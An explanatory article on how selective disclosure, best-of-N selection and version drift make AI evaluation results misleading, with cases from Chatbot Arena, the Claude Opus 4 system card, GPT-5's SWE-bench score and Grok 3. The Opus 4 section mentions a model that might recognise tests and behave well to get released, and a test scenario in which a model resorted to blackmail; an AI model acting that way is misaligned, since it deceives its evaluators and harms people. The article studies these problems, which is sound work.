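# Selective disclosure and version drift in AI evaluation results

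## What does a reported evaluation result vouch for?

Selective disclosure and version drift can make an AI system's published test results misleading even when every number is true. Selective disclosure means leaving out results that would have changed the reader's mind. Version drift occurs when the system changes after a test, or between tests, but the old result is still reported under the same name. Developers cite test results when they release a model, and customers and regulators rely on them, though the conventions for reporting them are new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency's January 2026 announcement of a draft guide, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

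### Evaluations, snapshots, aliases and harnesses

An evaluation is a test of an AI system under stated conditions, with a rule for scoring what the system does. A typical evaluation asks a language model several hundred questions and counts the right answers. Others give the model a computer and a job, such as repairing faulty software, and check whether the repair works. A fixed, reusable set of questions or tasks is called a benchmark. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks, but notes that others call the set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. The wider sense is more useful here because most problems arise outside the question set.

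A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers save the weights during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. A model with one public name may have had many snapshots, including some that the developer tested but never released.

Programmers select a hosted model by putting its name in a request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes family identifiers, such as "GPT-5", which refer to a product line, from snapshot identifiers, which refer to one fixed version. An alias is a name that can point to different snapshots over time. Google documents Gemini aliases that always point to the latest stable version. According to a copy of Google's change log at Tech Dev Notes (2026), the alias gemini-flash-latest began pointing to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, so programs using it got a new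 model with no change to their own code. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. Anthropic states that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot and that claude-sonnet-4-5, one generation older, is an alias, though neither name includes a date. *Silent Updates* lists claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias.

The harness, or scaffold, is the software that runs a model through a test and supplies its prompts, tools and memory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, for example, is freely available and includes ready-made parts for prompting, tool use and grading. Small decisions built into a harness also affect scores. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper on AI-graded tests, includes among these decisions how the harness handles retries, refusals and answers that the scoring program cannot read. One harness may let the model try again after a garbled answer, while another marks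 the answer wrong.

Developers publish the results of a model's safety and capability tests in a system card, which some companies call a model card or a model report.

### A score as a claim with five parts

A reported evaluation result is a claim about which system was tested, under which settings, on which items, by which scoring rule, and after how many attempts or variants. Changing any of these may change the score. Suppose a system card contains the line "Model M: 71% on benchmark B". The March snapshot of M, with its safety filters off, a high reasoning setting and a given harness, might have answered 100 questions drawn at random from the 200 in B. A second model might have graded the answers against a written rubric. The 71% might be the mean of five runs, done after the developer had tried three prompts on other questions.

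A report of an evaluation result has to identify the exact snapshot of the system that was tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to say which instances of a model they tested and whether any was identical to the one they released. Its sample answer lists two timestamped builds of an imaginary model, a near-final one without safety measures and the final one with them.

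The system under test consists of the snapshot and its settings. The settings are everything else that shapes the output, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word), the limit on answer length, the tools, the filters and the harness. They also include the provider, the company whose computers run the model, because providers may compress the weights or reduce how much text the model can take in. The International Network warns that the same model can differ materially in capability from one provider to another.

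Reports also omit these details most often. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and checked whether each included the minimum information someone else would need to rerun the test. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one item; the length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Some of the missing settings may be recorded in places the collection doesn't cover, so these figures may slightly overstate the problem. But more settings were missing when developers reported on their own models. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

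A benchmark's name may not tell readers which test items were used. Reuel and colleagues traced a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known family of mathematics problems, to its source and found that it was the accuracy on "advanced-math", one subdivision of MATH-500, which is itself one member of the family. Developers also shorten and alter benchmarks, sometimes for good reasons. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI, for its report on the o3 model, changed a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to one with open answers to make it harder and more realistic. Scores on the altered test are not comparable with scores on the original. Under STREAM, a developer that used only some of the items should state how many the full test had and how it chose among them.

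A scoring rule can be as simple as matching a letter against an answer key. For open answers, evaluators now usually grade with another language model, called a judge. They then need to specify the judge as fully as the model it grades, including its snapshot, its settings and the text of the rubric. *Thumb on the scale* also calls for a noise floor, the share of rulings that change when the same judge grades the same items twice. In one of the paper's test conditions, that share was nearly as large as the share that changed when a different judge graded the items.

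A reported score also depends on the number of tries. One common metric, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, which is informative as long as the reader knows *k*. It is harder to see how many prompts, settings or model variants the evaluators tried before the run they published. Testing N variants, or one variant N times, and reporting only the best result is called best-of-N selection, and it can raise a score by chance alone. The International Network advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report on another, and to record every setting they tried and discarded.

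A reader can seldom check any of this against a second source. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported on the same model and metric in just 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for random variation between runs, so some of the disagreement is noise. The rest presumably comes from differences in unstated parts of the claim.

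### Two gaps between the record and the reader

Selective disclosure is reporting some evaluation results and leaving out others in a way that changes what a reader would conclude. Every report omits things, so an omission counts only if a competent reader, shown the missing results, would revise a conclusion that the report invites. People will sometimes disagree about whether an omission meets this test, and there is no formula to settle it. An announced omission is less serious than a hidden one, because a reader who knows that a result is missing can at least take that into account.

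*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation actively misleading. McCaslin and colleagues list several forms under the heading "selective testing or disclosure practices". A developer may publish the results of danger tests only for the version with safeguards switched on, which makes the model look safer than it will be once somebody gets around the safeguards. It may test several variants of a model to suit a particular benchmark. Or it may compare its new model's scores with outdated scores for a competitor's model, which combines selection with a mismatch of versions.

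Version drift is a gap between the system that was tested and the system readers think the result describes. It arises when the system changes between tests, or between testing and use, while its name or reported result stays the same. If the system changes between two tests reported in the same table, the table becomes a composite result, meaning that its entries come from different versions but appear to describe one system.

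New weights are only one source of version drift. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers: the model itself; the surrounding system, which includes prompts, filters, tools and routing (the rules that decide which model answers a request); and the surface, where the chat website and the programmers' interface may behave differently. They define a silent update as an undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour. Announced updates also cause version drift if old scores are still shown under the product's name. To rule out drift, a reader would need a chain of custody, meaning a checkable link from the published result to the exact system tested, and from that system to the one now in service.

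The essay *Version Drift* defines version drift more broadly, including "evaluation drift", in which the test changes. For example, someone repairs the scoring script or replaces the judge, and the score changes even though the model hasn't. This makes scores harder to compare over time. But it is a change in the scoring rule or the items, and calling it version drift would confuse it with the question of whether the system is still the one that took the test.

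Version drift is a change in the system itself, whether or not its inputs have changed. Elsewhere in machine learning, "drift" often means a change in the incoming data. For example, a fraud detector trained on last year's payments becomes less accurate when this year's customers pay differently, even though no engineer has changed it.

### Contamination, test awareness and fabrication

Contamination can also spoil a result. It means that the training data included the test questions, or close copies, so the model's score overstates how well it can answer new ones. This can happen even when a developer reports every result and the system has not changed. The usual defence is to keep the questions secret, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a July 2026 programme built on test data that the models have not seen.

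A model may also recognise a test from contextual cues and behave differently than it does in use. This can happen even when every result is reported and the tested version is the one deployed. The International Network notes that evaluators cannot rule this out by checking whether the model mentions the test.

Fabrication means reporting a number that no test produced. Selective disclosure and version drift involve genuine numbers, so checking the numbers one by one does not expose either practice.

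### Three hard cases

If a server crashes during a run and the evaluators discard the run and start again, this is ordinarily not selective disclosure, because the crashed run produced no complete result and the restarted run replaces it. But this holds only if the crash had nothing to do with the score. If the server fails when the model writes extremely long answers, and the model writes its longest answers to the hardest questions, discarding the crashed runs removes the hard questions. Evaluators can also bias the result by looking for technical faults only in runs that scored badly. Most long runs have a fault somewhere, so the evaluators will find reasons to discard low-scoring runs while keeping high-scoring runs with the same faults. Fixing a rule in advance for which runs to discard prevents this bias, and reporting how many runs were discarded and why lets readers judge whether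 the crashes were related to the score. The International Network recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes this information easy to report.

If a developer improves a model after testing it and publishes the old score without retesting, that is version drift, even though the model got better. An old score on a coding test does a buyer little harm, because it probably understates what the product can do, but on a test of dangerous capabilities, understatement is the harmful kind of error. McCaslin and colleagues observe that earlier snapshots are often less capable than the released model. They give full marks to a report based only on an earlier version if it estimates the difference, even in a brief verbal description. The estimate keeps readers from mistaking the old score for a measurement of the released model, though there is still no such measurement.

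*A developer makes a small change after testing and says so in a footnote.* If the footnote says what changed and which results it affects, a careful reader of the document is not misled, and there is no version drift in the sense defined above. A vague footnote such as "we have made minor improvements since testing" does not meet the operational definition in Abraham and Bucknall, which counts a change as disclosed only when the disclosure ties it to a specific named version and an effective date. A change that looks small can also have a large effect, since one added line in a system prompt can alter behaviour more than a further round of training. Headline scores also get copied into news stories and procurement files without their footnotes, and readers there can be misled through no fault of the developer.

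### Why intent is not part of either definition

None of these verdicts depended on anyone's intent. Whether a reader overestimates a model because the developer hid a bad result or because two teams failed to compare notes, the reader holds the same false belief and will make the same mistake. A definition that required intent would exclude the second case.

Published reports also seldom contain evidence of motive, and innocent explanations are often plausible. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies producing model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with many in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure. In these conditions, a team can fail to run a test on a late snapshot, or publish a table with outdated figures, without intending to deceive anyone. If a provider changes a system's configuration, an outside evaluator may even test the altered system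 without knowing it.

Staufer and colleagues are right that developers have a vested interest in favourable results, and that companies under evaluation, in AI as in other fields, have strong incentives to game their audits. These incentives are a good reason to demand fuller reporting from everyone, but weak evidence about why any one number is missing, because a company with a strong motive to make its model look good also makes ordinary mistakes. The essay *Version Drift* recommends that outside evaluators report the change they observed and leave the cause open unless they can show it, and the same approach makes sense for a missing result. Intent matters a great deal in deciding whom to blame or punish, but establishing it takes evidence such as internal messages and testimony, which a system card does not contain.

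## How much can choosing among results raise a score?

Best-of-N selection raises a score whether or not anyone intends it to, and probability theory gives how large the increase is. Its size depends mostly on how noisy each measurement is and how much the variants truly differ, and less than one might expect on the number of tries.

### The gain from luck alone

Suppose a developer has *N* variants of a model, all equally good, with the same true score *μ*. No test measures *μ* exactly. Each measured score is *μ* plus an error, whose typical size is the standard error, *s*. If the errors are independent and follow the bell curve, variant *i* scores

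$$X_i = \mu + s Z_i$$

where each *Z* is a standard normal draw, meaning a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the *N* scores is *μ* plus *s* times the largest *Z*. On average, then, a developer who reports only the highest score overstates the truth by *s* times *c*, where *c* is the average value of the largest of *N* standard normal draws. To find *c*, write Φ(*z*) for the chance that one draw falls below *z*. All *N* draws fall below *z* with probability Φ(*z*) to the power *N*, so

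$$c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, d\left[\Phi(z)^N\right]$$

For two variants, the integral is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For more variants, a computer has to work it out. The last two columns give the average overstatement in rating points for two sizes of standard error.

| Variants tested (*N*) | *c* | Gain if *s* = 5 | Gain if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
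| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 25.1 |

The variants here are equally good, so the whole gain is luck. If the developer retested the winner, its score would on average fall back to *μ*.

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. Ten tries raise the score by about one and a half standard errors, and ninety more add less than one. To double the gain from ten tries, a developer would need more than 500. Halving the standard error halves the gain at every *N*, but it takes about four times as many questions or votes.

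Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the best of two or more independent scores overstates the average score, whether or not the errors follow a bell curve. If one score has probability *F* of falling at or below a given value, the probability that the best of *N* scores does so is *F* to the power *N*, which is smaller unless *F* is 0 or 1. The best score therefore tends to be higher, unless the scores don't vary at all.

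The independence of the errors matters more. Choosing the best score gains nothing from an error that all the tries share, because it raises or lowers every score together. For example, if every variant answers the same 100 questions and the questions happen to be easy, all the scores are too high, whichever one is chosen. When half of the variance in the errors is shared, the gain is multiplied by √½, so the best of 20 tries with *s* = 10 gains 13 points instead of 19.

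The same arithmetic applies to percentage scores. If a model would answer 71% of all possible questions correctly, and each test uses a new random sample of 100 questions, its score has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The best of ten such scores averages 78%.

### Private tries on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of best-of-N selection in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as an academic project in 2023 and is now run by an organisation called LMArena. In each "battle", a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. A model rated 50 points higher is predicted to win about 57% of battles, and one rated 100 points higher about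 64%.

Singh and colleagues audited the Arena with data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of them work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena, and they say openly that their own experience of submitting models prompted the study. The public data leave out battles with unreleased models. To find those, the researchers wrote a script that joined 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. (The Arena discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity, so the script didn't disturb the ratings.)

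The researchers used this method to count 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, compared with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that accept images, for a total of 43. A model's own account of its maker is imperfect evidence. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers could not identify the makers of 14 other models. But even with a moderate miscount, Meta's total would still be well above any other company's.

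The audit does not show how much Meta gained by testing variants privately, so an estimate has to come from other evidence. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, states that one provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place. This shows an opportunity for selection followed by a good result, but the researchers had no access to the private variants' scores and could not compare the chosen variant with the others. Llama 4 was also a family of models, so the 27 may not all have been candidates for the same place on the leaderboard.

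The researchers and LMArena also disagree about how open private testing was. The researchers call it an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred providers, and note that they saw no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena answers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many variants as the system has room for. It adds that it had evaluated nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

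Even if LMArena is right about all of this, its published policy does not make individual ratings easier to interpret. Under that policy, the Arena published results only for publicly available models, so a visitor who knew the rules still could not tell whether an entry was the only one its maker had tried or the best of 27.

### Two submissions of the same model

Singh and colleagues made private submissions of their own to measure the gain directly. In March 2025 they entered Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that accepts images, twice under different names, without telling LMArena that the two were identical. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The team also entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

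LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals, and that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap. The revised paper includes the intervals, which extend about 21 points either side of each score. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. With that much error, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. So LMArena is correct that the gap is ordinary noise.

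This doesn't count against the researchers, because best-of-N selection raises scores through ordinary noise. A provider that always published the better of two such results would gain 0.56 × 11, or about 6 points, on average. One pair of submissions is far too little to measure that gain, so the experiment is best read as an illustration. It also shows that a small gain in points can affect rank. A model with a 17-point advantage wins only about 52% of battles, but on a crowded leaderboard that advantage made a difference of four places.

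The two 32B variants probably did differ in how well they pleased the Arena's voters. Their intervals overlap too, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is larger than luck easily explains. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here about 17 points. The observed difference of 38 points is 2.2 times that, and two equally good models would produce a gap this large less than 3% of the time. The paper describes the two scores as "the extreme ends" of what the variants obtained, and if the researchers chose them from several readings, the true figure is higher than 3%.

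### The disputed simulation

The largest gain reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes from a simulation, and the paper gives two sizes for it. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, because choosing the best of 20 variants gains at least as much on average as choosing the best of 10. Neither the NeurIPS abstract nor the slides Singh and colleagues prepared for the conference give a size. LMArena's criticisms refer to a gain of 100 points or more, so the figure in the summary box may be left over from an earlier draft. The 50-point figure is the better one to cite because the main text and appendix agree on it.

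The appendix also makes it possible to see where the points come from. According to Singh and colleagues, the standard error of an Arena rating is about 347.4 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which comes to 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. They then estimate the gain with a formula,

$$\text{gain} \approx s\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

and get 17.7 points for the best of 50 identical variants. The formula is a standard approximation for very large *N* and runs high for the numbers that occur here. The exact multiplier of 2.25 gives 14.3 points. LMArena, which ran its own simulation starting from real Arena data, puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. As far as pure luck is concerned, then, the two sides are only a few points apart, and both are a long way below 100.

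A gain of 50 or 100 points requires variants whose true ratings differ. If those ratings have a standard deviation of *σ* around the family's average, the measured ratings have a larger standard deviation, √(*σ*² + *s*²), and the best of *N* exceeds the average by *c* times that. In the appendix's example, *σ* is 20, and the best of 20 variants measures about 39 points above the average, or 51 by the paper's approximation. Gaining 100 points from ten variants would require a *σ* of about 65.

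The paper does not derive the 20 from measurements of real variants. LMArena says, correctly, that the researchers chose the variance arbitrarily and that it largely determines the result. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* also objects that the simulation drew ratings directly from bell curves without using the Bradley–Terry model. The revised paper addresses this second objection by describing simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, but it does not change the choice of *σ*.

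The Aya-Vision-32B pair offers a crude check on the guess that *σ* is 20. The two variants differed by 38 points, which suggests a *σ* of about 24 after subtracting what noise contributes. An estimate from one pair could easily be off by a factor of two or more, so this only shows that 20 is not an absurd guess. The gain from selection depends heavily on *σ*. It would be about 13 points for 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and about 42 points for 27 variants with a *σ* of 20.

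### What fresh votes remove

*Feedback on Figure 7* also faults the simulation for conflating picking a better variant with picking a lucky one. The formula above can separate the two. Of the total gain, a share of *σ*²/(*σ*² + *s*²) is real and the rest is luck. With *σ* = 20, *s* = 6.3 and 20 variants, about 36 of the 39 points are real and fewer than 4 are luck.

New votes on the winning variant will remove the 4 points, because they are independent of the chance errors in the old votes. They will leave the 36 points, because the variant really does win more battles. LMArena considers that a good thing. In its first public statement, which The Decoder reported, it defended pre-release testing as a legitimate way to learn which variant people prefer, and its technical note lists helping to select the best model as one purpose of a benchmark.

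Someone choosing a released model to chat with has no reason to object that its maker picked it from many variants, as long as the rating reflects real preferences. But the rating can mislead someone who uses it to judge which company builds better models. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models in which the weaker family ranked higher because its maker could choose among many variants, while the other maker submitted only one. The comparison between makers can therefore be wrong even if every rating is accurate.

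A variant can also be better on the Arena without being better at much else. In another experiment, the researchers trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the Arena share of the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the size of the gain on the live Arena remains unknown. Still, the experiment shows that tuning a model to one kind of test can greatly improve its results on that test without improving them on another. Collecting more Arena votes would not reveal this, because they come from the same kind of test.

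LMArena's claim that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" as votes accumulate is also open to question. A rating behaves roughly like an average over all the votes. If a model starts with 3,000 pre-release votes and a rating 11 points too high through luck, and the old votes stay in the average, the rating is still about 6.6 points too high (11 × 3,000/5,000) after 2,000 new votes. It takes 27,000 new votes to reduce the excess to about 1 point. Discarding the pre-release votes once the model is public would remove the excess immediately.

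In its reply, LMArena promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* likewise treats scores from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. The threshold of ten looks too high, because the first few variants add the most to the score. Choosing the best of ten equally good variants with 3,000 votes each adds 9.8 points by luck alone, compared with 14.3 for fifty. The limit of three variants that the researchers suggest would still leave more than 5 points.

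All of this assumes that the model on the leaderboard is the one people can use. If the winning variant is never released, new votes make its rating a more accurate measure of that variant, but not of the product. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena did not guarantee that the two matched, a weakness that Meta's Llama 4 entry had just brought to public attention.

### Passing a safety test on the twentieth try

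Safety tests often end in a verdict instead of a rating, and for verdicts the arithmetic of repeated tries is harsher. Suppose that an unsafe checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing a certain test by luck. The luck may lie in the random element in the model's answers, in which scenarios the evaluators happened to draw, or in the rulings of an AI judge. The chance that 20 independent tries all fail is 0.9 to the power 20, or 12%. At least one passes with probability

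$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If an unsafe checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing a test on each independent try, the chance of at least one pass is 41% after five tries and 65% after ten. With a stricter test that it passes only 1% of the time, the chance is still 18% after twenty tries.

Retrying a test until a model passes makes the pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a safe checkpoint passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, and that a reader initially thinks the two equally likely. After one planned test and one pass, the reader should be about 90% confident that the checkpoint is safe. Now suppose the developer was prepared to try up to twenty times and stop at the first pass. A safe checkpoint would almost certainly pass at least once, but an unsafe one would do so 88% of the time, so a pass should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 53%. If the developer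 reports only the final run, the reader sees the same result in the system card in both cases.

The 88% figure assumes that the tries are independent, which they seldom are in practice. If a test gives the same result every time on the same checkpoint, repeating it doesn't raise the chance of a pass. Checkpoints from one training run also resemble each other, so a flaw that makes the first one fail will often make the next nineteen fail too. Both facts lower the figure. Training between tries can raise it if the model learns to handle the test scenarios and little else. Training can also make the model safer, as intended, in which case a later pass partly reflects real improvement.

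A second, independent test of the chosen checkpoint serves the same purpose as fresh votes on the leaderboard. An unsafe checkpoint that passed the first test by luck has only a 10% chance of passing the second, which reduces the overall risk from 88% to just under 9%. This only works if the developer runs the second test once and accepts the result. If the developer responds to a failure by picking another checkpoint and repeating both tests, the second test becomes part of the selection.

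In tests of dangerous capabilities, a low score is the favourable result, so a developer that reports the lowest of *N* runs understates the capability by the same *c* times *s*. Reporting the highest score is less misleading in these tests, provided the report states the number of runs. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try as often as they like, so its best performance over many tries may be what matters.

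### Testing snapshots until they pass

Developers typically test snapshots throughout training and use the results to decide what to train next, rather than running a test twenty times on one finished model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, led to a public argument about whether safety results from this process mean much.

A critic of the Opus 4 card argued that the process has an unstated stopping rule. The developer runs the same tests on successive snapshots, adjusts the training, and releases a model once enough of the tests come out well. Any model released under this rule will have passed most of the tests, so the passes are weak evidence of safety. A bad model could pass by luck and fail similar tests, it could have learned to behave well only in the tested situations, or it could be deceptive, recognising the tests and behaving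 well in order to be released. The critic doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive in this way, but said that little in the card supported that doubt, since a card for a deceptive model might have looked much the same.

The critic wanted the developer to keep some tests out of the training process and run them only on the final checkpoint, and also wanted more outside testing of that checkpoint. But the critic saw a problem with the held-out tests. If the model does badly on them, the developer will presumably try to fix it, and the results will then influence training as other test results do. At best, they will do so rarely.

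Several Anthropic employees who had worked on the assessment replied, one stressing that these were personal views. One said the description didn't fit, because most of the assessment had been an open-ended search for inputs that made the model behave badly, done by people and automated tools, rather than a fixed set of questions to pass. The team also hadn't trained away everything it found. In one scenario the model resorted to blackmail. Apart from some general efforts to improve the model's character, the team left this behavior alone, because it didn't understand the cause and training on near copies of the scenario would have been too narrow a fix.

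The blackmail case is good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, since a developer that trained until every test passed would not have had that failure to report. But the same employee conceded that an open-ended search does not remove the problem, because a developer can keep training until its best investigators no longer find anything, which is also a stopping rule. The employee replied that the team had not iterated very hard on this release, but outsiders have to take that on trust.

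A second employee said the real rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The team kept track of which tests had influenced training and relied more on the others, but it had not saved any test for the end. The employee also thought that testing many snapshots strengthened the conclusion, because if Opus 4 were hiding bad intentions, it would probably have revealed them at some stage of its development, and the team had not found the pattern it feared in early snapshots or similar past models.

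That argument and the critic's are compatible because they concern different uses of the same results. Testing twenty snapshots gives a developer twenty chances to catch a failure, so more testing helps if the developer weighs every result. But if it only looks for a snapshot that passes, each additional test is another chance to get a pass, which makes any one pass weaker evidence. The employees' account suggests that Anthropic did something closer to weighing every result, but readers of the card couldn't confirm this because they had no complete list of results by snapshot.

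The employees also objected that the critic was asking too much of the document, because the alignment assessment was not a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The case for releasing Opus 4 rested mainly on the judgement that it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, together with protections against misuse. This is a fair answer for that model, but it will stop holding as models become more capable. Another participant in the discussion asked how tests that were never meant to demonstrate safety would come to do so, possibly within months.

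Reporting the number of tries would take little effort and would help readers judge whether a pass could be due to luck. For example, if an unsafe model passes a test one time in ten, then twenty unsafe snapshots would produce two passes on average, so two passes in twenty tries could easily be luck.

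## Which results do AI reports leave out?

An AI report can leave out anything from a few test questions to the entire account of a model's safety. It helps to judge an omission by whether readers know about it and whether the missing part could reverse the conclusion. If a developer announces an omission that could reverse the conclusion, readers should treat the conclusion as unsettled.

### Twenty-three coding problems

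When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it opened its announcement for programmers with a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. The model receives a program's code and a description of the bug, and must write a fix that passes automatic tests. The announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), discloses that the score covers only 477 of the 500 bugs and lists the other 23 by name. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI added a disclaimer about the 477 bugs after the launch, when it corrected a badly drawn chart.

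A reader who knows how many items are missing can work out the best and worst cases. If a model scores *p* on the items that count, and *m* of the benchmark's *n* items are missing, then

$$p\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right) \;\le\; \text{full-set score} \;\le\; p\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)+\frac{m}{n}$$

A hypothetical model that scores 70% on 477 of a benchmark's 500 problems has solved 334. If it would have failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full set is 334 out of 500, or 66.8%. If it would have solved them all, its score is 357 out of 500, or 71.4%. The range is 4.6 points wide whatever the reported score, but for a high-scoring model most of it lies below that score.

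GPT-5's score on the full set could be anywhere from about 71.5% to 76.1%, a range that includes the 74.5% scored by Anthropic's competing model, Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic had tested an earlier model on 489 problems, but its later releases used all 500, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks. To stay ahead of Opus 4.1 on the full set, GPT-5 would have had to solve at least 16 of the 23 missing problems. It solved about three-quarters of the others, so it would be expected to solve about 17 if the missing ones were of ordinary difficulty. The omission could therefore reverse the ranking. But a lead of 0.4 points amounts to two problems in 500, which is not good evidence that GPT-5 was the better programmer. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind the benchmark, ran GPT-5 in its own harness and found that it performed about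 as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and that Claude Opus 4 remained unbeaten.

OpenAI gave two slightly different reasons for the gap. Under a chart, it described the 23 as problems whose solutions "did not reliably pass" on its infrastructure, and in a footnote as problems that "could not run" there. The difference matters a little, because somebody has to decide to ignore the results of an unreliable problem, whereas a problem that can't run produces no results. There is decent evidence that OpenAI did not pick the 23 to suit GPT-5. It had left out the same number for GPT-4.1 earlier that year, and The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives 477 as the count for its o3 and o4-mini models. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 problems, typically because their tests need network access or depend on incompatible software.

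For GPT-4.1, OpenAI also published a lower limit, saying the score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing problems counted as failures. The GPT-5 announcement left out the equivalent drop from 74.9% to 71.5%, which would have shown readers that the lead over Opus 4.1 depended on excluding the missing problems.

### Dropping a whole benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and published its reasons. It had audited 138 of the problems, chosen because o3 did not consistently solve them, and concluded that the benchmark still had faults despite its expert review. Looking at a model's failures is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct repairs, but it won't find tests that accept wrong ones. An audit of this kind therefore mostly reveals errors that make models look worse than they are.

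Other organisations kept running the benchmark, so we can see what readers missed. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in the same harness. OpenAI's model was third, only four problems behind the leader. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so high. OpenAI announced that it was omitting its score, which would hardly have changed anyone's view of the model.

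A benchmark that a developer runs and never mentions is much harder to document. The closest well-documented parallel is the model variants that developers tested privately on a leaderboard in 2025. Researchers could count those variants only because the models were answering questions from the public.

### Weaker settings for competitors

A chart can also leave out a result for another developer's model. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) states that xAI obtained this score with "cons@64" (consensus at 64), in which the model answers each question 64 times and its most frequent answer counts.

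Consensus can greatly raise a score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 40% of its tries, and its wrong answers are scattered. A single try scores 0.4 on average, but over 64 tries the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one, so the consensus answer will score 1.

Data Phoenix, a newsletter, gave the single-try scores as 77.3% for Grok 3 and 82% for the smaller Grok 3 mini. An OpenAI employee complained that xAI was comparing its consensus scores, which used 64 tries, with a single-try score of 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. On single tries, OpenAI's model was ahead of both of xAI's, and the comparison didn't show which would score highest if all three used consensus. xAI named its method in the text, so it didn't hide how it got 93.3%. But readers had no matching figure for o3-mini-high, and they needed to know what "cons@64" meant to notice.

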